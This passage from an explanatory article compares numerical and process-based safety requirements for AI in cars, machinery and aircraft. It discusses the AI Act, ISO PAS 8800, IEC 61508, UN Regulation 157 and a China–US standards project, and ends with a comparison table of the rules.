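Li Bo argues for numerical criteria from a regulator's point of view. Existing international standards on AI in cars contain only general principles, and the new project is meant to turn these into measurable criteria. Some companies also want clear limits, which they can plan for. Rao Qing, a chief architect at the automated driving company Momenta, told China Daily that large-scale commercial use has to be based on "clear regulatory benchmarks".

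*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a 2023 critique of the draft AI Act, proposes making statistical tests on random samples the compulsory core of every assessment. Two manufacturers can follow the same process and keep equally good records, yet one's network can miss people ten times as often as the other's. Both would pass a rule that checked only the process.

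ISO argues for process requirements in PAS 8800, citing the variety of applications and the speed of change. The European Parliament and the Council reasoned similarly in the Omnibus when they dropped plans for a compulsory template for monitoring AI systems after sale, so that providers could tailor monitoring to their organisation. Engineers who work with IEC 61508 have a further reason to prefer process requirements. Tests can't confirm very low failure rates in a reasonable time, so a strict numerical target may lead to calculations that look precise but rest on untested assumptions.

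ISO's argument is convincing for model metrics such as the safe radius, which have no common unit. It is much weaker for failure rates, because IEC 61508 has applied the same SIL targets across very different industries for decades, even as their technology changed.

Regulation No. 157 can set numerical requirements, such as its formula for vehicles cutting in, because it covers one function on one type of road. A single article of the AI Act covers toys, lifts and medical devices, so "appropriate" may be the most precise requirement it can set.

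### The rules compared

| Document | Legal force | Metric named | Threshold given | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028, not directly to machinery, cars or aircraft | Accuracy metrics of the provider's choice | None; the provider sets its own before testing | Tests and technical documentation; harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity |
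| prEN 18229-5 on robustness | Voluntary; presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public |
| Machinery Regulation | Law from 20 January 2027 | None for AI | None; standards supply SILs or performance levels | Notified body's assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Random hardware failures per hour | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D | Development records, analysis and tests |
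| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Validation targets of the developer's choice | None | Scenario analysis, tests and driving data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Typical model metrics in an informative annex | None | Assurance argument, re-evaluated in service |
| China–US project on AI in cars | Planned international standard | Failures per operating hour | One per 10,000 hours for the car; AI subsystems to follow | Planned: safety analysis, tests and monitoring |
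| Chinese standard for levels 3 and 4 | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 | None reported for AI models | As safe as a qualified, attentive driver | Simulation, field and road tests; safety processes |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where adopted | Time to collision | A formula for cutting in; no collision in a set pedestrian test | Track and road tests, audit |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Law | Deaths per hour of operation | 10⁻⁷, as an example | Safety management audit, tests and simulation |
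| EASA concept paper on AI | Guidance | Bound on the generalization error | None | Learning assurance |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Voluntary; useful if authorities accept it | Left to the developer | None for AI models | Records of a defined development process |
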